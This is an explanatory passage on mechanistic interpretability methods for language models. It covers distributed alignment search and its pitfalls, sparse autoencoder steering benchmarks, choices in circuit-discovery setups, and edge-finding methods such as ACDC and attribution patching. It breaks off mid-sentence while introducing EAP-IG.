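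A method therefore needs to separate the concept from its surroundings in many layers to get a high average, but in only one to get a high best-layer score. Someone who needs a single working feature may care more about the best-layer score. But picking the highest of many scores tends to select lucky results, and with only 50 colour questions in each test set, a three-point gap between best-layer scores means very little. The average also drops when a method fails in layers where the concept may not exist.

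None of the methods found the carry convincingly. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as no better than chance and those for Llama-3.1 as faint signs of success. They suspect the results differ because a number such as 25 is one token in Llama-3.1 but two in Gemma-2. A low IIA could mean either that the models don't use a carry or that they represent it in a form these methods cannot find.

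On IOI, the researchers looked for the two signals that Wang and colleagues had found in the S-inhibition heads, the repeated name and its position. They predicted the logit difference with a simple linear model and measured the squared error. Assigning whole heads to each signal gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. The signals therefore seem to be partly separated between heads and further separated within them.

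One team submitted two extensions of DAS to a shared task later in 2025, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) compared them with the original in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One extension passed the features through a nonlinear function during training, and the other added a small neural network. On Llama-3.1, the simpler extension raised the average IIA from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. The gains on the colour questions were at most four points. On the carry, where earlier methods had failed, the simpler extension scored 53, against 54 for ordinary DAS, and the team submitted no result for the other extension.

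### Information the model does not use

A feature can track a concept perfectly without affecting anything. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a three-unit network that makes this easy to see. For an input $x$, its hidden values and output are

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

A probe could read $x$ from $h_1$ without error, but $h_1$ has a weight of zero in the output, so changing it does not affect the output. The network uses $h_3$ instead. A probe would be equally accurate on both units, so a probe alone cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds.

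A more powerful probe can be more misleading, because it may learn the answer from the labelled examples instead of finding it in the model. Researchers have tried to control for this by measuring how well the same probe memorises arbitrary labels, or by reporting its complexity along with its accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the field never settled on a solution.

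### An intervention that opens a new path

Intervening rules out $h_1$ on its own. Makelov and colleagues used the same network to show that an intervention on a combination of units can still mislead. The second unit, $h_2$, is always zero, but it would affect the output if something changed it. Makelov and colleagues call such a unit dormant. Take the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, and use it to patch from an input $x'$ into a run on $x$. The hidden values become

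$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$. The patch works perfectly, as if the direction contained the input. In fact, $h_1$ supplied the information and the patch pushed it into $h_2$, where it never goes in normal operation.

MLP layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on the rest of the model. DAS can combine a direction from this disconnected space with a dormant one, because it optimizes only for the intended change in output.

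Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the position signal in IOI, once in the layer 8 MLP, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant role, and once in the residual stream after layer 8. For each patch, they measured the percentage drop in the logit difference between the two names. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

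| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the MLP, most of the effect vanishes without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the model's preference for the correct name. It is a strong warning sign when patching a direction works better than patching the whole layer that contains it. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern in the larger GPT-2 XL when patching facts, such as making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

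The residual stream is safer because everything earlier layers pass on at a given position goes through it. An MLP layer lies beside this route, so the real signal can bypass it while the patch creates another signal. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues also calculated which direction would shift the name movers' attention most. It was close to the one DAS found, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

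Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the patched directions are facts about how networks represent information. They note that the MLP direction had an IIA of 4.2%, while GPT-2's accuracy on the task was 91.6%, and they would have taken that result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had preferred the logit difference because several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the final answer.

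The reply also challenges the test that removes the disconnected part. In the three-unit network, even the genuine direction, $h_3$, has such a part. If the remainder is left shorter than length one, patching along it from an input of 1 to an input of 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test seems to reject the genuine direction. Rescaled to length one, as patching normally requires, the remainder gives the full output of 5. The misleading direction would then pass as well, because the network has a single output and both directions become the same once the disconnected part is removed. This toy network therefore can't validate the test, though it can show how the problem arises.

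The disagreement matters less if the aim is only to control the output, since the patch does change it. But the results for the whole MLP layer are hard to dismiss if the claim is about where the model normally carries the position signal. Before accepting such a claim, it makes sense to patch the whole component and repeat the patch without the disconnected part.

### Finding a variable that isn't there

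DAS uses a rotation, which can only find information in straight directions. Some concepts may have a more complicated form, which a more flexible map between the activations and the algorithm's variables could capture. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the map's flexibility, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still identify the input and that, for every possible output, some setting of each layer's activations produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify both prompts from the activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and set the activations to produce that answer.

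Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they tested whether Pythia models had a variable for the order of the names in IOI. Pythia is a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. With a flexible map, IIA reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. The researchers could also align the map with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained version of the model they followed through training, and its score roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task.

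The flexible map scored poorly when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training, which revealed part of the problem. New prompts with familiar names did not reveal it. The shared-task extensions of DAS are also nonlinear, and Arad and colleagues say they need further validation for this reason.

A search limited to linear maps can also score above chance on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues applied ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a linear map, to untrained networks. It could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above chance in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layers were far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because DAS had more random structure to search through. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control for any learned search.

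A researcher can get a high score on a trained model and still misname the variable. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for whether one word implies the other. A second search inside that subspace then split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The model had stored both words there, and the relation between them could be recovered from their identities.

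The same check gave a different result for a small network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found variables for the equality of each pair, with an IIA of up to 100%, while the best search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. The researchers could not break the equality variable down into the identities of the objects, which makes it much more plausible that the network computes equality at that point.

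### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

MIB measures how well methods isolate a variable in a narrow task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measures how well methods detect and steer concepts in ordinary text. Wu, Arora and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from lists of SAE feature descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the supervised methods learned from only 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it.

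The detection test included deliberately difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't do well by forcing the concept into nonsense.

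Simple methods performed best. Difference in means was among the best at detection, and prompting was the best at steering, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples, did well on both.

Part of the difficulty is choosing the right SAE feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov improved steering scores considerably by discarding features with little effect on the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They replaced automatic feature labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. To match features to tags, they compared how often each feature fired in each post with the post's tags. A feature for baseball should fire in most posts tagged "baseball" and in few others. After dropping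 rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each.

With these features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, but prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. They also tested whether SAEs did poorly on AxBench because too many of their features were active at once. They found signs that both sparser and less sparse SAEs can be used for steering, which makes this explanation less likely.

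This is good evidence that bad labels and poor feature selection had limited SAEs' performance. It is weaker evidence that SAEs would outperform other methods on a concept chosen in advance, because keeping the 50 best matches favours concepts that the SAE represents well. The method also needs thousands of tagged posts, which could be used to train a probe or subtract class means directly. SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, since the supervised methods then have no labels to learn from.

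## Setting up a circuit search: behaviour, counterfactual prompts, metric and units

A circuit search starts with choices that people make. Conmy and colleagues divide the work into three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that brings it out, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
2. Choose the units, such as attention heads or neurons, that will be the nodes of the computational graph.
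3. Patch the model repeatedly to remove as many unneeded nodes and edges as possible.

Researchers usually repeat these steps with slightly different prompts or units until they are satisfied with the explanation. Conmy and colleagues concede that ACDC does not fully automate even the third step, because it tends to miss some kinds of component and its results depend heavily on its settings. The choices in the first two steps also limit what any algorithm can find in the third.

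### Choosing the behaviour and the prompts

A narrowly defined behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret. The model also has to show the behaviour reliably. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small answered 92% of IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of the multiple-choice colour questions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) kept only the IOI prompts that the model answered correctly. For a test of gender bias, they instead kept prompts on which bias led the model to a wrong answer, because they wanted to explain the bias.

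Each prompt then needs a counterfactual. Patching detects only the parts of the model that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual determines which parts it can find. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Names in the counterfactual prompt | What changes | What patching can find |
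|---|---|---|
| Alice and John … John | The name of the indirect object | Parts that carry this name |
| John and Mary … Mary | Both names, but not which position repeats | Parts that carry names, but not those that carry only positions |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which of the two names repeats | Parts that carry the name or position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name repeats | Parts that respond to the repetition |
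| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and none repeats | All the parts that handle the names or the repetition |

Suppose we replace "Mary" with a random name, as in the first row. "John" still repeats in the same place, so the heads that detect the repetition and the S-inhibition heads should send nearly the same signals on both prompts. Patching them would have little effect, and the search would return mainly the heads that copy the name. The resulting circuit would explain why the model answers "Mary" rather than "Alice", but not how it rejects "John".

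Changing the second "John" to "Mary", as in the third row, tests how the model chooses between the two names in the prompt. Patching now reveals the S-inhibition heads, but this counterfactual also misses part of the circuit. The previous-token heads act at "went", before the prompts diverge at the second "John". Information only moves forward, so these heads' activations are the same in both prompts and patching cannot reveal them.

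Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. *Query Circuits* (2025) notes that some counterfactuals in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark only relabel the options, for example from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model needs the same scientific knowledge for both versions, so a search with these pairs would mostly find the components that produce the label.

The choice of counterfactual can affect a circuit's size more than its mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found this when it compared four ways of altering the input to ESM-3, a language model for proteins, in a search for the circuit that recognises repeated sequences.

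Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with swapping in a similar word. In a search for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from word swaps. On IOI, noise made one duplicate-token head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps. The noise had largely destroyed the head's normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words, which keeps the prompt similar to those the model normally handles. Neither method found more than one of the three name movers by patching one head at a time.

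Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing the prompt slightly while exploring, to narrow down what each component tracks, and more broadly when confirming a finished circuit. Conmy and colleagues left it to future work to vary the counterfactuals systematically.

### Choosing a metric and an ablation

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has two advantages for IOI. It is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that make a name likely to come next. It is also roughly additive, because each component adds its output to the residual stream. Probabilities are not additive. If only the two names were possible, increasing the logit difference from 0 to 2 would raise the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 88%, but increasing it from 4 to 6 would raise the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other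 metrics.

The logit difference can still mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that overwriting all of GPT-2 small's attention heads with values from prompts that swap the subject's name changes the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. If someone starts from the swapped prompt and tries to restore the original answer, a patch that just breaks the model and gives both names equal logits would raise the difference from −3.55 to 0, which looks like restoring half of the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately can reveal that the patch broke the model.

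The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output of the model with that of the circuit:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

$P(t)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the probability that the circuit gives to it. The divergence is zero only if the two probabilities are equal for every token. Computing it doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, but it also includes differences unrelated to the behaviour.

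Conmy and colleagues generally prefer KL divergence for automated searches. An algorithm that selects for a high logit difference can discard the negative name movers, which lower it, and produce a circuit that favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Some small IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a metric that works well for measuring one patch can fail when an algorithm makes thousands of decisions to maximise it.

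Researchers must also choose what replaces the activations that the search removes. Zeros require no other prompts, but zero has no special meaning for most activations and can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. An average over many prompts is somewhat closer to normal. A counterfactual prompt supplies values that the component actually produces, and it lets researchers change one property while holding others fixed. When several counterfactuals seem reasonable, using an average avoids choosing among them, which is why Haklay and colleagues used averages in their gender-bias test.

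Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with different metrics and ablations and compared the results with known circuits. Two of these came from toy transformers that the program Tracr compiled from known algorithms. One transformer computes what proportion of the symbols so far are an "x", and the other reverses a list. The docstring task is to predict the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The scores summarise, over many thresholds, how many of the known edges ACDC found and how many other edges it included, with 1 being a perfect score.

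| Task | KL, counterfactual values | KL, zeros | Task metric, counterfactual values | Task metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Compiled: proportion | – | – | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Compiled: reversal | – | – | 0.20 | 1.00 |

KL divergence did much better than the task metric on IOI and greater-than when combined with counterfactual values. However, an older pruning method did better on IOI with the logit difference than with KL divergence. ACDC never found the negative name movers when it used the logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, where the circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

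On the language tasks, zeros usually did worse than counterfactual values. In one docstring search with the same threshold, zeros gave a circuit of 177 edges, compared with 98 for counterfactual values, and the larger circuit reproduced the model's output less well. But on the compiled models, zeros recovered both circuits perfectly and counterfactual values did poorly. Counterfactual values can fail when a component depends only on a token's position, which is the same in both prompts. However, Conmy and colleagues had already scrambled the position information in the counterfactual inputs, so this does not explain the low scores.

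Only the compiled models in the table have circuits that are known with certainty. For the others, ACDC gets a high score by agreeing with researchers who may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, so their result is not a good reason to use zeros in a language model, but it does show that the usual choice of ablation can hide a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues found that counterfactual values led to better circuits than averages, though they also used counterfactual values to score the circuits, which favours this choice.

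### Choosing the units

The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, but splitting each head's input into query, key and value shows whether an edge affects where the head attends or what it copies. The split also makes the graph larger and the search slower. Without the split, one of Conmy and colleagues' IOI searches took eight minutes on a single graphics processor, while some of their larger experiments took hours.

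Individual neurons give more detail. In the compiled proportion model, ACDC isolated exactly the neurons and parts of the residual stream that the algorithm uses. Searching at this level is practical in a tiny model, but the number of possible edges grows quickly with model size. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and dividing only the parts that matter.

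Another decision is whether to select whole components or the individual edges between them. Selecting a component keeps every edge that leaves it, including the irrelevant ones. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits of whole components generally scored worse for this reason.

Each unit can also have a separate node for every token position. Conmy and colleagues did not do this in their docstring search because it would have been much slower. The earlier manual study had found a head with different functions at two positions, and ACDC's graph could not separate the two functions. For a 15-token prompt, separate nodes would increase GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges to 480,000, before counting connections between positions.

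### Searching position by position

Ignoring positions can also make a search select the wrong edges. If an edge scores 5 at one position and −5 at another, its total is zero and the search discards it. An edge that scores 1 at each of 15 positions ranks above an edge that scores 10 at a single position, although the second may do something much more specific.

Haklay and colleagues measured both effects on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges by the sum of their positive and negative scores across positions, and again by the sum of the absolute scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same rule to different samples of prompts. Ranking by the sum of absolute scores and by the highest score at any position gave a similar difference of 17.5%.

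Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also scores connections between positions, which run through attention. To score the effect of an earlier token's key on a head, for example, it calculates what the head would output if that key came from the counterfactual prompt. The estimated effect on the metric $M$ is

$$(z^* - z)^\top \nabla_z M,$$

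where $z$ is the head's normal output at the later position, $z^*$ is its output with the replaced key, and $\nabla_z M$ is the gradient, which describes how sensitive the metric is to small changes in $z$. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from a search that ignored positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

All the greater-than prompts have the same number of tokens, but in most datasets the fifth token of one prompt has nothing to do with the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore use a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans in a fixed order. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the "subject" span. The program adds up the scores within each span and averages these sums over the prompts.

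Designing a schema by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. It wrote three schemas from different samples of the data and merged them. If the merged schema fit fewer than 80% of the sampled prompts, the process started again. The language model then assigned the tokens of each prompt to spans. Software discarded any prompt with spans out of order or tokens that did not belong to exactly one span, and accepted the run if at least 90% of the prompts remained. One of three attempts usually succeeded.

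These checks test only the form of the labels. A prompt can pass with tokens assigned to the wrong spans, and Haklay and colleagues kept such prompts because they had no general way to detect them automatically.

A sensible schema may also fail to match how the model processes the text. Working from the text alone, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When the researchers marked the tokens that most influenced the studied model's output, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did. With this information, circuits from automatic schemas were about as faithful as those from human-designed ones. On IOI in Llama-3-8B they were slightly more faithful, possibly because the human-designed schema was made for GPT-2 small.

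The researcher still chooses the prompts, the counterfactuals and the metric. Every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order. For example, a schema with the labels "subject" and "indirect object" could not cover both "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John", because the roles appear in different orders.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

Even a well-designed search normally returns one circuit per dataset, which assumes the model handles every prompt in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when that assumption is false by mixing additions, such as "10 + 50 =", with questions about which object is in which box, then searching for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and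 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

On each task, the mixed circuit did at least as well as the specialised circuit, so measuring faithfulness did not reveal that the mixed circuit combined two mechanisms. The combination showed up when its edges were compared with those of the specialised circuits: 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. In an ordinary study, researchers would not have the two separate circuits for comparison, and they might look for a single algorithm that does not exist.

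The same thing may happen within one task. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of object, and compared 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, so one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. Both circuits failed on the other variant in only seven pairs, four of them variants of IOI. These seven are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

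They therefore propose grouping the prompts before searching. For each prompt, software estimates how much every edge contributes to the output, keeps the edges that account for 99% of the total, and compresses the resulting pattern of contributions into 20 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar patterns, and an ordinary circuit search runs on each group.

When the data mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs. In four of those pairs, the circuits divided cleanly, each working on a different variant. Random groups produced any such division in only two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. In the tests within a task, the researchers set the number of groups themselves, because the algorithm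 made too many when the number was left open. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would not know the right number, and would also have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging over prompts by tracing a separate circuit for each one. Their method, ACC++, needs a single run of the model and no counterfactual prompt. It explains why a head attends from one token to another. Before the model converts it into an attention weight, the attention score is

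$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_{i,k} (o_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the attending token and the attended token, and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits $x_d$ into the outputs $o_i$ of earlier components, and $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. Each term is one earlier component's contribution along one direction. ACC++ removes the most influential contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges. It does the same for the attended token, then repeats the process for earlier heads.

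Franco and colleagues grouped the resulting IOI circuits by how many edges and directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, which is similarly small, they fell into more families, which followed the wording of the prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already found subtle differences between the circuits for the two name orders, though earlier studies had treated them as a single circuit.

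The two GPT-2 families share many heads, but one name mover receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack", several heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the indirect object comes first, this signal would pick out the wrong name, and the circuit uses more general cues about sentence structure. A search that recorded only which heads matter would miss this difference. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only suggestive, because a language model both wrote and judged them.

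ACC++ removes the need to write counterfactual prompts, but researchers still have to choose which answer to trace, set the attention threshold and decide how different two circuits must be to belong to separate families. It also does not trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal.

Different-looking circuits do not always mean different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in a copying task and obtained circuits with different edges. The circuits still worked on one another's prompts, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the model computed the answers differently. Their comparison did not cover the signals inside a component, where Franco and colleagues found the clearest difference. Before concluding that two families of prompts use different mechanisms, researchers should run each family's circuit on the other family's prompts.

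## Finding the edges automatically

Once researchers have chosen the prompts, the metric and the units, a program can select the edges. It can delete them one at a time and measure the effect, estimate all their effects from a few gradients, or train a switch for every edge. These methods differ greatly in speed. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on the same 200 IOI prompts, a gradient method took 21 seconds and one-by-one deletion took more than five hours. The methods also fail in different ways, mostly because the effect of one edge depends on which other edges are present.

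### Deleting one edge at a time

ACDC, the program from Conmy and colleagues, begins with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and save its activations.
2. Go to the output node and pick one of the edges that lead into it. Replace what this edge carries with the saved counterfactual value, leaving all earlier deletions in place.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
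4. After testing every edge into this node, move back to the next node and repeat until reaching the input.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the graph that remains so far and $\tau$ is the threshold, ACDC deletes an edge $e$ when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

A higher threshold usually gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so researchers usually try several.

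On greater-than prompts, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. These edges covered all five types of component in the circuit from that work. That is encouraging, but recovering every type of component is easier than recovering every edge.

The rule compares each reduced graph with the previous one, so small increases in divergence can add up. With a threshold of 0.001, ACDC could delete 1,000 edges that each add 0.0009 and end with a divergence of 0.9. This may partly explain why ACDC did badly on Bhaskar and colleagues' IOI prompts, which used 30 different sentence templates. A circuit with about 1,100 edges had a divergence of 0.92, whereas choosing randomly between the two names would give about 0.69.

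ACDC tests each edge at most once, and each test takes a run of the model on all the prompts. The number of runs therefore grows linearly with the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of nodes, although *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the growth as exponential in the number of nodes. The number of runs can be well below the number of edges, presumably because a node that has lost all its outgoing edges no longer needs its incoming edges tested. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per behaviour in GPT-2 small.

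ACDC is still too slow for larger models. CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta, has about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, and each run of the model takes roughly 110 times as much computation. If Bhaskar and colleagues' five-hour search scaled in proportion, it would take about eight years on the same processor. ACDC is best suited to finding compact circuits in small models. In Khadka's comparison with two other methods, it found the smallest faithful circuit for eight of ten behaviours and came within three edges of the smallest for a ninth. For the tenth, naming a country's capital, it found no faithful circuit at any of the three thresholds tried.

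### Redundant edges and self-repair

Suppose edges A and B carry the same signal, the model needs only one of them, and the threshold is 0.05. If ACDC tests A first, removing it adds 0.02 to the divergence, so ACDC deletes it. Removing B would then add 0.60 because nothing would carry the signal, so ACDC keeps B. If ACDC tests B first, it deletes B and keeps A.

Either circuit reproduces the behaviour, so A's absence from the first one does not show that A plays no part in the model. By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers first and, within a layer, edges from higher-numbered heads first. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but it can determine which edge ACDC keeps.

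A method that tests each edge in the intact model makes a worse error here. It measures 0.02 each for A and B, discards both, and raises the divergence by 0.62. Testing pairs of edges would reveal the problem, but GPT-2 small has about 512 million pairs.

In the IOI circuit, for example, when Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers, backup heads took over and the logit difference barely changed. This compensation is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect. It is harder to detect than simple duplication because a backup head may do little until the main head is disabled. A search can then delete the main head with almost no change in the output, keep the backup because it is now essential, and return a circuit that the model does not normally rely on.

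Whether a backup head activates can depend on whether the program removes edges or whole heads. If it cuts only the edge from a name mover to the output, later heads still receive the name mover's normal output, so a backup that responds to that output stays inactive. Ablating the whole head removes its signal everywhere and can activate the backup. The same head can therefore look important in a search over edges and unimportant in a search over components.

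Bhaskar and colleagues looked for such differences by removing each edge of a finished circuit twice, once from the circuit and once from the full model. On all four of their tasks, edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit. But some edges had a small effect in the circuit and none in the full model, perhaps because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. They recommend checking anything learned from a circuit on the full model, whichever method found the circuit.

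### Estimating all the effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the thousands of separate tests with an estimate. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the metric $L$ is

$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$. The first factor is the change in what the edge carries. The second is the sensitivity of the metric to a small change in what $v$ reads. If the output of $u$ changes by $(2, -1)$ and the gradient is $(0.3, 0.1)$, the estimate is $2 \times 0.3 - 1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

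Running the model once on each prompt gives the outputs of all the components. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives the gradient at every component's input. The program can then score all 32,000 edges by multiplying numbers it already has. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top $k$. They call this method edge attribution patching (EAP).

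KL divergence does not work as the metric for EAP. The divergence between the model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

On three tasks that researchers had already studied by hand, EAP matched the known edges better than ACDC on two and worse on one. But in a small transformer that completes docstrings, its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching, and they tended to be about twice as large as those effects. For the edges with the largest errors, the metric changed quickly at first as the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, then levelled off, whereas EAP assumed it would keep changing at the initial rate.

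A rough estimate can still rank edges usefully if the important ones stand out. Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the edges EAP had kept, and the combination matched the known docstring circuit better than EAP alone. EAP is therefore a good choice for a first pass, or for a model too large for other methods.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients can also underestimate an effect, sometimes almost completely. Suppose the metric depends on an activation $x$ through $\tanh(x)$, a function that rises steeply near zero and flattens out towards 1. On the original prompt $x = 4$, and on the counterfactual prompt $x = 0$. Patching changes the metric by

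$$\tanh(0) - \tanh(4) = -0.999.$$

At $x = 4$ the curve is saturated, meaning nearly flat, with a gradient of 0.00134. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in $x$, which is $-4$, and estimates an effect of only $-0.005$. The edge looks irrelevant, although removing it destroys almost the whole signal. Something similar can happen in an attention head that already gives 99% of its attention to one token. A small change to its query has little effect, but a completely different query can redirect that attention.

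We can solve this by sampling the gradient along the path from 4 to 0. If we divide the path into five equal parts, the midpoints are 3.6, 2.8, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4. The average gradient at these points is 0.2498, and multiplying by $-4$ gives $-0.999$. This method is called integrated gradients because the average approximates an integral along the path.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with edge attribution patching to make EAP-IG. They run the model on blends of the two prompts' token vectors and average the gradients:

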